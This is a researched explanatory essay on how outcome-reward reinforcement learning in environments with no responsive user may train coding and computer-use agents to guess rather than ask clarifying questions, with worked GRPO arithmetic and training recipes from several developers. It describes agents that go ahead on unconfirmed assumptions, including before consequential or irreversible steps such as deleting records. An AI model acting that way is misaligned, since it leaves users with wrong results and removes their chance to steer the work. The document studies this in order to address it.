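# How reinforcement learning without a responsive user affects whether AI agents ask for help

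## Reinforcement learning for agents, and what it means for an agent to ask

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act. The model writes a command or a mouse click, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. Coding assistants that fix bugs on their own are the best-known example. Developers train a model to predict text, fine-tune it on demonstrations of the behaviour they want, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make whatever the model did in the better attempts more likely. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), a report on training an open model this way, describes reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards as the dominant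 way of improving a model after its initial training.

Until recently, an attempt usually consisted of one prompt and one response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, uses "agentic reinforcement learning" for the newer setting, in which the model calls tools, sees their results and continues for many steps. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the final state that gets a score.

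An automatic check needs no user present, but a person using a finished coding agent can usually answer questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) note in *HIL-BENCH* that Claude Code includes a tool for questioning the user and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. One argument is that this difference between training and use does harm, because an agent trained where questions get no answer will learn not to ask them and will keep guessing when it later works for someone who would gladly reply.

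### A coding episode

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 72 billion parameters on several thousand bug reports from public Python projects. Their paper, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, includes one of the tasks in full. It comes from DeepChem, a machine-learning library for chemistry. After someone overwrote part of a dataset with fewer rows, the function `get_shape()` still returned the old size, ten rows instead of nine. The bug report gives code that triggers the fault, along with the expected output.

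The episode begins in a sandbox, an isolated container holding the project's code as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. The model receives a system prompt and the text of the bug report. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and exactly one command, and the harness (the software around the model that supplies its prompt and tools and controls when an episode ends) runs the command and returns the output. The model can use ordinary shell commands, a few tools for searching and editing files, and `submit`, which ends the episode. In a good run on the DeepChem bug, the model would roughly write a script that reproduces the wrong shape, search for the function that overwrites the data, read it, change it (the project's own fix added one line), run the script again, and submit.

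The agent cannot use any of these tools to contact a person. The system prompt includes the instruction "Do not ask any questions to the environment", with the explanation that the environment can only execute commands. A turn with a question and no command would return a formatting error.

After the agent submits its work, a program scores it. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The harness collects the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to the original repository and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests reproduce the bug, so they fail on the old code and should pass on the new code. Pass-to-pass tests check that nothing else broke. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The tests are hidden in the sense that they are part of the scoring, while the agent works from the bug report. The DeepChem task has just one hidden test,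 which builds a ten-row dataset, drops a row and checks that the reported size is nine. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of a later run on about 280 such tasks, describes the same 0-or-1 reward but a sandbox with no network, whereas *SWE-Master* leaves the network on so that the agent can install packages.

A reward like this, computed only from the final result, is called an outcome reward. Every step before the last receives zero, so the total for the episode is whatever the tests give at the end. Developers often add other terms to it. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with every turn beyond the tenth. In their first training stage, which caps episodes at 40 turns, the penalty reaches a full point at the cap, so a correct patch receives a reward of 0.5 if submitted on turn 25 and zero if submitted on turn 40.

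### A computer-use episode

Training an agent to operate a desktop works in much the same way, except that the agent uses a screen instead of a shell. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the format of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on real operating systems. Each task has an instruction in plain language, a saved snapshot of a virtual machine with certain files and windows open, and a scoring script. The agent receives screenshots and sends back mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes until it finishes, something crashes or it runs out of steps. The script then inspects the machine and returns a number. For an instruction to add a chart to a spreadsheet, the script might open the saved file and look for the chart.

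The scoring varies more here than in coding. *OpenComputer* (2026) gives partial credit based on the fraction of final-state checks that pass. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) replaces the script with a second model that can read images. This model gets only the instruction and the last screenshot, not the agent's earlier actions or reasoning, and returns 0 or 1. The agent's earlier actions, including any questions it asked, therefore affect the score only through what they changed on the final screen.

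### From a score to an update

How much a model can learn from a score of 1 depends on the task, because a 1 is ordinary on an easy task and rare on a hard one. The training algorithm therefore compares each episode's reward with a baseline, and the difference is the episode's advantage. A positive advantage makes the episode's tokens more probable in future, a negative one makes them less probable, and the size of the advantage scales the change.

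Older algorithms train a second network to estimate the baseline, which is expensive when that network is about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without it. The model attempts the same task several times and the attempts serve as one another's baseline. For attempt *i* with reward $R_i$, in a group whose rewards have mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, the advantage is

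$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. Golubev and colleagues, whose episodes are far longer, used groups of ten and a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which computes the advantage in the same way.

If three of ten attempts at the DeepChem bug pass and none incurs a length penalty, the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of about +1.53 and each failed one about −0.65. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is +3 and the nine failures get about −0.33 each. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Golubev and colleagues discard such attempts.

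*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation produces the largest advantages on tasks where nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model behind a commercial code editor, gives this as a reason for leaving the division out, since small differences in behaviour would otherwise receive enormous weight when every attempt in a group is equally correct. Equally correct attempts can receive different rewards in Cursor's training because the reward also includes terms for communication and coding style and a penalty for length. A production reward therefore need not depend only on outcomes, so a claim about how training affects asking may not hold for every reward.

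The formula yields one number per episode, and plain GRPO applies it to every token the model wrote, in every turn. If one of the three successful attempts above spent five turns in the wrong file before finding the bug, those five turns get the same +1.53 as the turn that fixed it. If a failed attempt began with an excellent diagnosis, the diagnosis gets −0.65.

Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*, measured how common this misplaced credit is. They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) with GRPO on two simulated environments, one of household chores described in text and one of online shopping, and compared each action with a graph of moves known from successful attempts. In both environments, about 40 per cent of the actions in successful episodes matched no valid move. GRPO reinforced them along with the rest, because its formula gives every action in an episode equal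 credit. To test whether such actions do harm, the researchers took one household episode, inserted four bad steps into its history without changing the state of the room, and let the model continue 50 times. It succeeded 58 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent with a clean history. This test used one selected episode and a weak model, so the size of the drop may not generalise.

Training treats a question to the user like any other turn. A pointless question becomes more likely if the episode succeeds, and a sensible one becomes less likely if it fails. Over thousands of groups these errors largely average out, and whether training encourages asking then depends on whether episodes that contain a question tend to score better than other attempts at the same task. Several methods assign credit step by step, including a variant in *DeepSeekMath* and the one that Ding and colleagues propose,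 but in 2025 Zhang and colleagues still considered credit assignment in long tool-using episodes largely unsolved.

### Kinds of asking

An asking action is a tool call or message in which an agent asks a user a question during a task. HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues built to test when agents ask, provides a tool named `ask_human` that takes a question as text and returns text. Agents can use such a tool for different purposes.

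A clarifying question addresses an instruction that has more than one reasonable reading or contradicts itself. One HiL-Bench task calls for a database query about countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently, so the agent might ask whether to include Turkey. Another task contradicts itself by requesting statistics on northern California schools and then naming schools in the south.

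An agent requests missing information when it needs a value that it does not have. For example, a database query about motor racing should count the "quick pit stops", but neither the instruction nor the database defines how many seconds count as quick. This kind of request overlaps with clarification, since "quick" is also a vague word. Trinh and colleagues classify the example as missing information because the query cannot run without a number. In both kinds of request, the task is underspecified, meaning that its instruction leaves out something the correct result depends on.

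An agent asking for confirmation already has a definite plan and seeks the user's agreement before a consequential step. For example, it might say, "This will delete 4,000 customer records from the live database. Shall I go ahead?" The user may say yes nineteen times out of twenty, but the question can still be worth the interruption because it prevents a mistake the other time. A disposable sandbox is a poor place to learn this because deleting data there affects no real users.

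Abstention is declining to answer or act because the information or ability is lacking. The harness in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) gives the agent a `fail()` action, alongside clicks and keystrokes, for tasks that prove impossible, such as those that need a login when the agent has no credentials. Help-seeking here covers clarifying questions, requests for information and confirmations. It excludes abstention because an agent that abstains does not wait for a reply. An agent without a password should ask for it if it has a responsive user, meaning a person or simulator that answers with information the agent lacks. In a silent environment, where no one provides such information, it should give up. Experiments on whether models will admit ignorance therefore bear on asking only indirectly.

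### Three claims

The argument that training affects whether agents ask for help contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the next is false.

The incentive claim is that an agent gains no reward by asking a question in an environment where nobody answers, and may lose some. The claim is about reward rules and task design, so one can check it without training a model, by examining how the harness handles a question, what the reward counts, and whether an agent could pass the hidden tests without the missing information.

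The learning claim is that agents therefore come to ask less as training goes on. Testing it requires counting the questions the same model asks before and after reinforcement learning, on the same tasks and with the same prompt. The incentive alone does not guarantee the result, because GRPO reweights behaviour that appears in the attempts. If a model never asks during training, no question can receive a negative advantage. Agents might also ask less for reasons unrelated to the reward. Before any reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 6,548 of its own successful attempts, all produced in a harness with no one to ask, so comparing the first model with the last could not separate the effects of the two stages. In their discussion, they remark that a 0-or-1 reward encourages an agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely. This diagnosis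 is plausible, but it concerns abstention rather than asking, and they did not measure how the tendency changed.

According to the carry-over claim, agents that learn not to ask during training keep that habit when they work with real users. Not asking is correct when the environment cannot answer, and a model might learn to withhold questions only when the prompt forbids them and there is no tool for asking. That rule would do no harm in a product that has an asking tool and a user available to answer. To test for carry-over, researchers would give trained agents underspecified tasks and a responsive user, then check whether the agents ask when the answer would change the result. A low rate of asking would be a defect, but attributing it to reinforcement learning would also require a version of the same model without that training, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

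## Why asking earns nothing when no one answers

The incentive claim follows from the reward rule and simple arithmetic. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows a coding agent that is building a daily sales report and does not know which time zone defines a business day. The agent pauses to ask the person it works for, but it could instead pick a time zone and carry on.

### When a question is worth its cost

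Let *q* be the probability that the agent passes the tests if it goes ahead without asking. Let *s* be the probability that it passes if it asks and reads the reply. Let *c* be the cost of the question in steps, tokens or the user's time, converted into units of reward. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so going ahead is worth *q* on average and asking is worth *s* − *c*. Asking pays when

$$s - q > c$$

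"Guessing" here means going ahead without asking, which can include a good deal of research. Wang and colleagues point out that the tests or the issue history may already answer a developer's question about intended behaviour. They also work out how quickly searching stops being worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.25. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.17, and if that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 0.10, because each failure makes it more likely that the records never held the answer. So the alternative to asking is to search sensibly and then go ahead, with *q* as the chance of success.

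Decision theorists call the gain from an answer its value of information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work from the 1960s and introduces REVOIR, an assistant that estimates this value before each move. REVOIR lists several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. To evaluate a question, it simulates the reply the user would give if a given hypothesis were true, revises the weights and scores the best action it could then take. It asks only if that score, after subtracting penalties for asking and answering, is higher than the score for acting at once, which is a more detailed version of the inequality above.

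REVOIR's bookkeeping seems to help. On ADAPT, a set of household planning tasks that test whether an assistant satisfies a user's preferences, REVOIR reached satisfaction rates of 56 to 59 per cent. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions reached 44 per cent, though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by around six percentage points. A language model simulated the users, so the burden on real people is a guess, but the comparison suggests that asking more questions does not necessarily produce better results.

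A question isn't valuable just because the agent is unsure of the answer. If the hidden tests for the sales report never check a sale made near midnight, the agent may be completely uncertain about the time zone and still lose nothing by guessing. In that case *s* equals *q*. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to methods that choose whichever question most reduces uncertainty, because that question may be irrelevant to the task.

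In principle, *s* should never be lower than *q*. An agent can always ignore a reply, so a truthful answer cannot lower a sensible agent's expected score if there is no penalty for asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this for their method, given enough candidate actions. Whether to ask then depends on how the gain compares with *c*.

When an agent asks several questions, the penalties add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent solves 20 per cent of a set of underspecified tasks without asking and 34 per cent when it asks three questions per task. If a solved task earns a reward of 1 and each question carries a penalty of 0.05, asking raises the average reward per task by 0.14 but incurs 0.15 in penalties. One question might still settle everything on some tasks, while no question helps on others. Better questions would improve the balance, and *Asking What Matters*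 (2026), a paper on clarification in software engineering, suggests that they could also reduce the burden on users.

When a task has several gaps, the inequality has to be applied to a plan of questions, with *s* as the chance of success at the end of the plan. Trinh and colleagues put three to five gaps in each HiL-Bench task, and an agent has to resolve all of them to pass. Suppose there are four gaps, each question carries a penalty of 0.05, and the agent guesses each gap correctly with probability 0.3 and does everything else right. Guessing all four succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time. Asking about one raises that to 2.7 per cent, a gain of about 0.02, which is less than the penalty, so an agent that weighs one question at a time would never ask. Asking about all four carries a total penalty of 0.2 but raises the chance of success to 100 per cent. REVOIR looks only one question ahead,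 so it could stop too early on a task where only a complete solution earns a reward.

### The same question with three different replies

Suppose *q* = 0.4, *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.05. The agent guesses right 40% of the time, succeeds 90% of the time if it gets an answer, and loses 5% of the reward for a solved task each time it asks. The value of asking depends on how the environment responds to the question.

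| What follows the question | Average reward for asking | Average reward for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A responsive user supplies the missing fact | 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.40 |
| The harness returns a canned reply, such as "no user is available, continue" | 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.40 |
| The episode ends with the task unsolved | 0 | 0.40 |

With a responsive user, asking more than doubles the expected reward. The canned reply, however, contains nothing about time zones, so the agent has the same guess as before and has used a step. Whenever no one answers, *s* equals *q*, so the left side of the inequality is zero and the inequality fails for any positive cost.

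An agent may lose little reward by asking a question that gets a canned reply. Under the length penalty in Golubev and colleagues' first training stage, a question that wasted a turn early in a short episode would not reduce the reward, and one on turn 20 would reduce it by about 0.033. An agent close to its turn limit may also lose the chance to finish.

A question can end the episode if the harness treats any message without a command as the agent's final answer. The agent then gets the same reward as if it had given up. If giving up and answering wrongly both earn 0, any guess with some chance of success is better than asking, and the agent loses all of *q* by asking. With these numbers, that loss is eight times the loss from the canned reply.

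That calculation assumes the agent asks before doing the work. If the agent instead writes the report in UTC, saves it, and then ends with "I assumed UTC. Would you prefer local time?", the tests run on the saved files and it gets the same score as it would without the question. A pure outcome reward therefore discourages stopping to ask, but not guessing first and mentioning the guess afterwards. This may be good behaviour for a report, but it is much less useful when the guess involves deleting something.

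Wang and colleagues' model also helps to explain why guessing works better than asking in a sandbox. In each period, the human is available with probability *a*, so an agent waits 1/*a* periods on average for an answer, or ten periods if *a* is 0.1. The model requires *a* to be greater than zero. Its tasks finish only when the agent finds the missing fact in the records or gets it from the human, so if *a* were zero, an agent whose searches failed would wait forever. A coding agent in training can always submit something, and the tests will sometimes accept it.

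### What the training algorithm does with the difference

Suppose a model attempts the sales report eight times in an environment where a question ends the episode. It guesses in seven attempts, three of which pass, and asks in the eighth, which scores 0. The mean reward is 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO gives each successful guess an advantage of about +1.29. The failed guesses and the attempt that ended in a question each get about −0.77.

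Asking does no worse here than guessing wrong, but some guesses are right. The seven guesses average about +0.11, while asking gets −0.77 every time. Over many such groups, the updates make the model somewhat more likely to guess and considerably less likely to ask.

If a responsive user answers the eighth attempt's question and the attempt passes, its reward is 0.95 after the deduction for asking. Its advantage becomes about +0.92, and the average guesser's falls to −0.13. With the same model and algorithm, training now makes the same question more likely because someone replied.

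The canned reply has a weaker and noisier effect. An attempt that asks and gets "no user is available" still passes two times in five, and training then reinforces the useless question along with the rest of the attempt. Asking lowers the average reward by 0.05, which is small compared with the variation from guessing right or wrong. It takes roughly a hundred asking episodes for the standard error of their average reward to fall to 0.05. That is not many over a long training run, but a short run might not show the effect at all.

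The size of the push also depends on how hard the task is. If *k* of the seven guesses pass and the asker scores 0, the asker's advantage is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{k}{8-k}}$$

This is −0.38 with one success and −2.65 with seven. The pressure against asking is therefore greatest on tasks that the model can nearly always pass without help, where a question would have been unnecessary anyway. This counts at least partly in favour of silent training, since much of the asking it discourages is not useful. The harm comes from tasks of intermediate difficulty, where the model sometimes guesses right and an answer would have made it reliable.

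### Where the pressure is weak or absent

When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group, so if every guess fails, the attempt that asked is not penalised relative to the others. Trinh and colleagues included a task in HiL-Bench only if their reference models passed it at most 5 per cent of the time without the asking tool. At a pass rate of 5 per cent, all eight attempts would fail in about two groups out of three. If no one answered the model's questions during training, the tasks that most need a question would therefore teach it very little about whether to ask more or less often.

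This holds only if asking carries no penalty. Suppose that every guess fails, that the length penalty applies to failed attempts too, and that the attempt that asks is one turn longer than the rest. Seven attempts then score 0 and one scores slightly less. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is now tiny, so the asking attempt's advantage is −2.65 however small the penalty is. Cursor left the division out because of this kind of exaggeration. In practice, episodes vary in length for many reasons, so the asking attempt would seldom be the only one with a lower score.

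The pressure is also weak when the model hardly ever asks to begin with. Simplify the model's behaviour to one choice, asking with probability *p* and guessing otherwise. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of asking is

$$p(1-p)\,(V_{\text{ask}} - V_{\text{guess}})$$

where the two *V* terms are the average rewards in the table. With a gap of −0.4, the gradient is −0.1 for a model that asks half the time and −0.0004 for one that asks once in a thousand attempts, which is 250 times smaller. In groups of eight, the second model produces a question in about one group out of 125. Training cannot do much to a habit the model barely has.

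The same factor works against teaching a model to ask. If the model that asks once in a thousand attempts is given a responsive user, asking becomes worth 0.45 more than guessing, but the model asks so rarely that training almost never reinforces it. A model could therefore start agentic training already disinclined to ask, stay that way throughout, and behave just like a model that had the habit trained out of it.

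Most of the argument also assumes that the task has something worth asking about. When the instruction contains everything the result depends on, *s* equals *q* even if a user would answer, so the agent is right not to ask. Trinh and colleagues describe the standard coding benchmarks as fully specified. Training on such tasks without a responsive user penalizes only questions that a good engineer wouldn't ask.

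Fully specified tasks also give the same reward to an agent that never asks and an agent that asks only when the answer would change the result, because the two behave identically on them. Training on these tasks therefore does not favour the second agent over the first. If underspecified tasks are added but no user responds, the selective agent does worse, because it asks and loses 0.05, or 0.4 if the question ends the episode. It has an advantage only on tasks where needed information is missing and a user responds. Which of the two agents results from silent training on complete instructions depends on what the model was like beforehand and on how it generalises, and the incentive argument does not settle either.

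Developers rarely train a model on silent tasks alone, and other training data can offset the loss. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the tasks have a gap and a responsive user, that the rest are silent, and that the model has one general tendency to ask across all tasks. Each responsive task favours asking by 0.45. If the silent tasks return a canned reply, asking breaks even when *f* is 10 per cent. If a question ends the episode, *f* has to reach about 47 per cent. On these numbers, a modest share of interactive training would offset the canned replies, but offsetting harnesses that end the episode would take a much larger share. A model that could tell the two kinds of environment apart would learn a separate habit for each, whatever the mix.

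Developers can also subtract a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies the original odds of asking by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the average gain or loss from asking. For illustration, if a model starts out asking on 20 per cent of attempts and β is 0.1, the rate settles at about 13 per cent with canned replies (Δ = −0.05) and about half a per cent where a question ends the episode (Δ = −0.4). So the penalty preserves most of the model's tendency to ask when asking is slightly wasteful, but little of it when asking forfeits the task.

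Everything above is derived from the reward rule, so it shows the direction and rough size of the pressure but not how far any real model has moved.

### Who makes the argument, and in what words

Several researchers have made parts of this argument, usually while introducing a benchmark or training method. Trinh and colleagues come closest to making all of it. They object that on existing benchmarks, an agent that guesses luckily "will score identically" to one that asks. They add that developers train agents to complete tasks and satisfy human preferences, and that neither objective "penalizes an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem". Taken literally, this goes too far, because hidden tests that cover the missing requirement do fail a wrong guess. The reward's limitation is that it is 0 for both a wrong guess and a question that nobody answered.

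They argue that judgment about when to ask is "undertrained rather than untrainable", and they support this by training a model with a reward for good questions. "Undertrained" suggests that the reward never affected the skill, which corresponds to a gradient near zero in the terms used above. The incentive argument leads to the stronger claim that the reward works against the skill, which corresponds to a negative gradient. If the reward merely neglects the skill, a developer could fix the problem by adding some interactive tasks. If the reward works against it, the silent tasks would keep undoing that fix for as long as they continued.

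*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on dialogue agents that book restaurants and trains, also says that earlier work neglected asking, "optimizing agents as better followers rather than effective speakers". The paper calls it "uncertain" whether simple outcome rewards can lead agents to ask useful questions consistently, so it rewards the questions directly. But its agents talk to a simulated user, so asking can raise the outcome reward, and according to the table, this reward should favour questions. The doubt makes more sense as a worry that questions are too rare, and credit for them too noisy, for a real incentive to have much effect.

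Edwards and Schuster (2026) write in *Ask or Assume?* that current agents are "largely optimized for autonomous execution". They do not blame reinforcement learning specifically, and their remedy does not change the models' weights. They assigned one agent to notice incomplete instructions and another to write the code. The pair resolved 69.4 per cent of tasks in a version of a standard bug-fixing benchmark with information removed, well above a single agent's rate. If new software around a model can get it to ask sensible questions, its earlier training has not destroyed that ability, though it may have left the model unlikely to ask unprompted.

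*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of clarification skills in coding agents, reports that weaker models "either ask inefficient questions or make unsafe assumptions". In one example, CodeLlama-70B was told to "organize" a list, asked no questions, and wrote code that sorted it by ID in ascending order. Meta released that model in January 2024, before training on long tool-using episodes became common, so agentic training without a responsive user cannot be the whole explanation for guessing. Guessing by a current agent is therefore weak evidence about the effect of its reinforcement learning.

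The best-known complaint comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla. Trinh and colleagues quote a 2025 post in which he says that agents "don't ask humans, lack the right context, and try to one-shot everything". Blockchain.News' *AI Trends* (2025) summarises his post of 9 August 2025 as saying that heavy optimisation for benchmarks of long tasks has made models act more independently than ordinary users need. That is related to the incentive argument, but it concerns effort and autonomy in general, not unanswered questions. In January 2026 he still listed the failure to seek clarification among models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. According to The AI Corner's *Andrej Karpathy*, a newsletter digest of his views, reinforcement learning improves whatever a program can verify,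 which doesn't include knowing when to stop and ask. This is again the argument that training neglects asking, though the wording may be the newsletter's.

### When guessing first is the better policy

The inequality compares asking with making a final guess. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that this doesn't describe ordinary use, because a person who gets the wrong report can say so. They criticise earlier work on clarification for ending the conversation as soon as the assistant commits to an answer. In their version, the user can accept the result or correct it, and a correction also provides information.

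This changes the sums. Keep *q* = 0.4, *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.05, and suppose that a wrong guess draws a correction which costs the user *k* and is as informative as an answer would have been. Guessing first is then worth

$$q + (1-q)(s-k)$$

With *k* also equal to 0.05, guessing earns 0.91 and asking earns 0.85. The guesser avoids a question two times in five, and when it is wrong, its penalty is no larger than the asker's. Asking becomes the better policy only when the penalty for a correction exceeds 0.15, three times the penalty for a question. On a version of their question-answering task that allowed corrections, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR often estimated no benefit from asking a question over answering and waiting for the user's response.

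An agent that seldom asks may therefore be serving its user well, provided that its mistakes are visible and easy to reverse. A wrong time zone in a sales report might meet both conditions if somebody checks the figures. Deleted customer records do not, and neither does a wrong assumption in several thousand lines of code that the user discovers a month later. The cost *k* includes noticing the mistake as well as explaining it, and an agent that works unattended for hours tends to make both harder. Outcome rewards in a sandbox don't include *k*, so they cannot train an agent to distinguish mistakes that are easy to correct from those that are not.

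Easy corrections do not fully justify the models' behavior. In the same experiments, ordinary reasoning models did not adapt their questions sensibly to the situation, and they generally asked for fewer clarifications at higher reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it responds. The weights are the same at every setting, so training cannot explain a difference in asking between two settings. Anyone counting questions before and after reinforcement learning has to hold both the reasoning effort and the prompt fixed.

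## What coding and computer-use training environments contain

How strongly these incentives affect a real model depends on the environments its developers trained it in. Since 2025, several developers have published their training recipes, some in much more detail than others.

### How developers make coding tasks

Coding tasks are usually built from public records of past bug fixes. On GitHub, a large site for hosting public code, a programmer who fixes a reported bug submits the change as a pull request, often with new tests. The bug report and the tests then become a training task like the DeepChem one.

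Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a reasoning model the company trained from scratch, describes this process step by step. The engineers started with 102 million pull requests and kept the 4.87 million that had been accepted, touched fewer than 15 files, changed both code and tests, and linked to a bug report or similar issue. A language-model agent then tried to build a working copy of each project and succeeded for 2.08 million. The engineers also checked that the new tests failed before the fix and passed after it, and that the tests gave the same results on the training cluster. About 266,000 tasks remained.

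Many of these still had poor instructions. Some descriptions amounted to "fix things", with the expected behaviour visible only in the hidden tests, so the model, Microsoft AI says, "has to guess what the tests require". The company has another agent read the description, the code and the tests, score the task for clarity, and rewrite a weak description until it matches the tests without giving the solution away. After the rewrite, asking a clarifying question would no longer help the model.

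Rewriting vague task descriptions is reasonable in a harness where nobody can answer questions, since a reward for a lucky guess teaches the model very little. The alternative is to keep the vague description and supply a user who knows what the tests require, but this costs more to build. Rewriting also relies on the judgment of the agent that does it, so some vague tasks presumably get through.

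A developer can also delete a working feature from a project, ask the model to restore it, and check the result with the project's existing tests. The instruction has to describe the feature, but the surrounding code gives many of the missing details, because other parts of the program still call the deleted functions by name. An agent that searches the code well has less to ask about than it would when building something new.

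The difficulty filter also removes some tasks that would call for a question. Microsoft AI first runs 16 attempts at a task and runs another 128 only if the pass rate falls within a set range. This would remove a task if it depends on a missing fact that guesses almost never get right. It would keep a vague task that guesses solve fairly often, and training without a responsive user does the most harm on these tasks of intermediate difficulty.

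A short instruction can be sufficient if the agent can find the missing information itself. Cursor evaluates its models on tasks from its own engineers' sessions, with a median description of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a scoring job reports failure after three attempts although the second and third succeeded, and asks the agent to look at the code and the logs. The cause is a fault in how a build tool translated one keyword, which meant the error from the first attempt was never cleared. The engineer didn't know this, so asking him would not have helped. Cursor describes these prompts as underspecified, but in this case the logs and the code together contain the answer. Cursor also aims to make its training tasks resemble real sessions, but does not explain in its main account of the training how it writes the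 instructions or whether anyone replies to the model.

### What the harness does with a question

When a model sent a message without a command, the harness that Golubev and colleagues used returned a formatting error and continued the episode. Microsoft AI's coding agent has two tools, one for shell commands and one for editing files, and the loop ends as soon as the model sends a message that calls neither. The harness then passes the sandbox to the graders. The company does not discuss questions, but under this rule a question in plain text would end the episode.

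The engineers also confirmed for every task that an empty patch fails the tests. An agent that stops to ask before changing any code is therefore certain to fail, as in the worst of the three cases worked out earlier. Model-based judges can also provide reward by scoring how the agent interpreted the task. Such a judge might reward a good question, but the company doesn't mention one that does in its description of this stage.

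Microsoft AI uses the same loop for its other agentic tasks, more than 130,000 synthetic ones in settings such as travel booking and inventory management. Each has a request, a set of tools, a database in some starting state and a grader, but no one to reply to the agent. Some tasks list tools but can be completed without them, which teaches the model not to call tools needlessly. Teaching it when to ask for help would similarly require both tasks where a reply changes the result and tasks where it doesn't.

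Cursor is harder to place. It trains in a close copy of its product, and the tools that it lists for the model read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. None of them puts a question to the user. It also adds or removes tools for particular training environments, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model could ask during training even where the product allows it. Its penalty for length is more informative. If *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an episode, the penalty is

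$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where *k* and *q* are constants that set the curve's shape (this *q* is unrelated to the earlier chance of a correct guess). One more unit of effort adds $(1+kx)^{-q}$. Taking *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5 for illustration, an extra turn that counts as one unit costs about half as much in an episode of length 3 as it would at the very start, and a tenth as much in an episode of length 99. So a question costs more on a quick job than on a long one, and it can reduce the penalty if the answer saves the agent a search. Those are roughly the preferences of a busy user, provided that someone answers. Cursor also trains on the reactions of live users, which is a different kind of environment with its own problems.

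### The case for training on outcomes alone

Developers have good reason to train agents without a user, because it works. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards alone can be enough for long tasks, without step-by-step rewards, expert demonstrations or elaborate software around the model. The researchers tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine everyday applications and unit tests check the final state. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, on only 90 tasks, and the model attempted each one 32 times per update.

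Success on the standard test set rose from 22.8 to 79.5 per cent under the same limits on turns and text. With larger limits, a single run reached 86.9 per cent, which put it at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. Success was 67.6 per cent on a harder set that includes applications absent from training. Applying the same principles to software repair raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that human reviewers had checked, from 31.3 to 47.9 per cent.

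The researchers don't describe anyone who answers the agent in either setting. They list about a hundred "simulated users" in AppWorld, along with its applications and programming interfaces, but these seem to be fictional people with accounts in the applications, not users the agent can talk to.

The gains show that a model can learn to carry out complete instructions without help. During the AppWorld run, the average training reward passed 0.99, so nearly every training task was solvable without a question. The scores therefore do not reveal whether the agent became less inclined to ask. A better-trained agent also has fewer reasons to ask, because it can find more information for itself.

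Some details of the recipe would matter a great deal if vague tasks got into the training pool. One is the number of attempts per group. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* contains both successes and failures, and so teaches the model anything, is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt at a task has a 5 per cent chance of success (*p* = 0.05), the chance of at least one success is 34 per cent with eight attempts and 81 per cent with 32. The researchers use this to argue for larger groups, which let the model learn from its hardest tasks. Cutting the group from 32 to eight lowered the AppWorld score by 16.4 points, though it also gave the model fewer attempts to learn from overall.

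Suppose, though, that a task is hard because its instruction omits a fact that an agent guesses correctly one time in twenty. In a group of eight attempts, all would usually fail, so the task would not affect training. A group of 32 would usually include a correct guess. If it includes exactly one, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about +5.6 and every other attempt about −0.18, including any that stopped to ask. Larger groups therefore make it more important to fix vague instructions before training.

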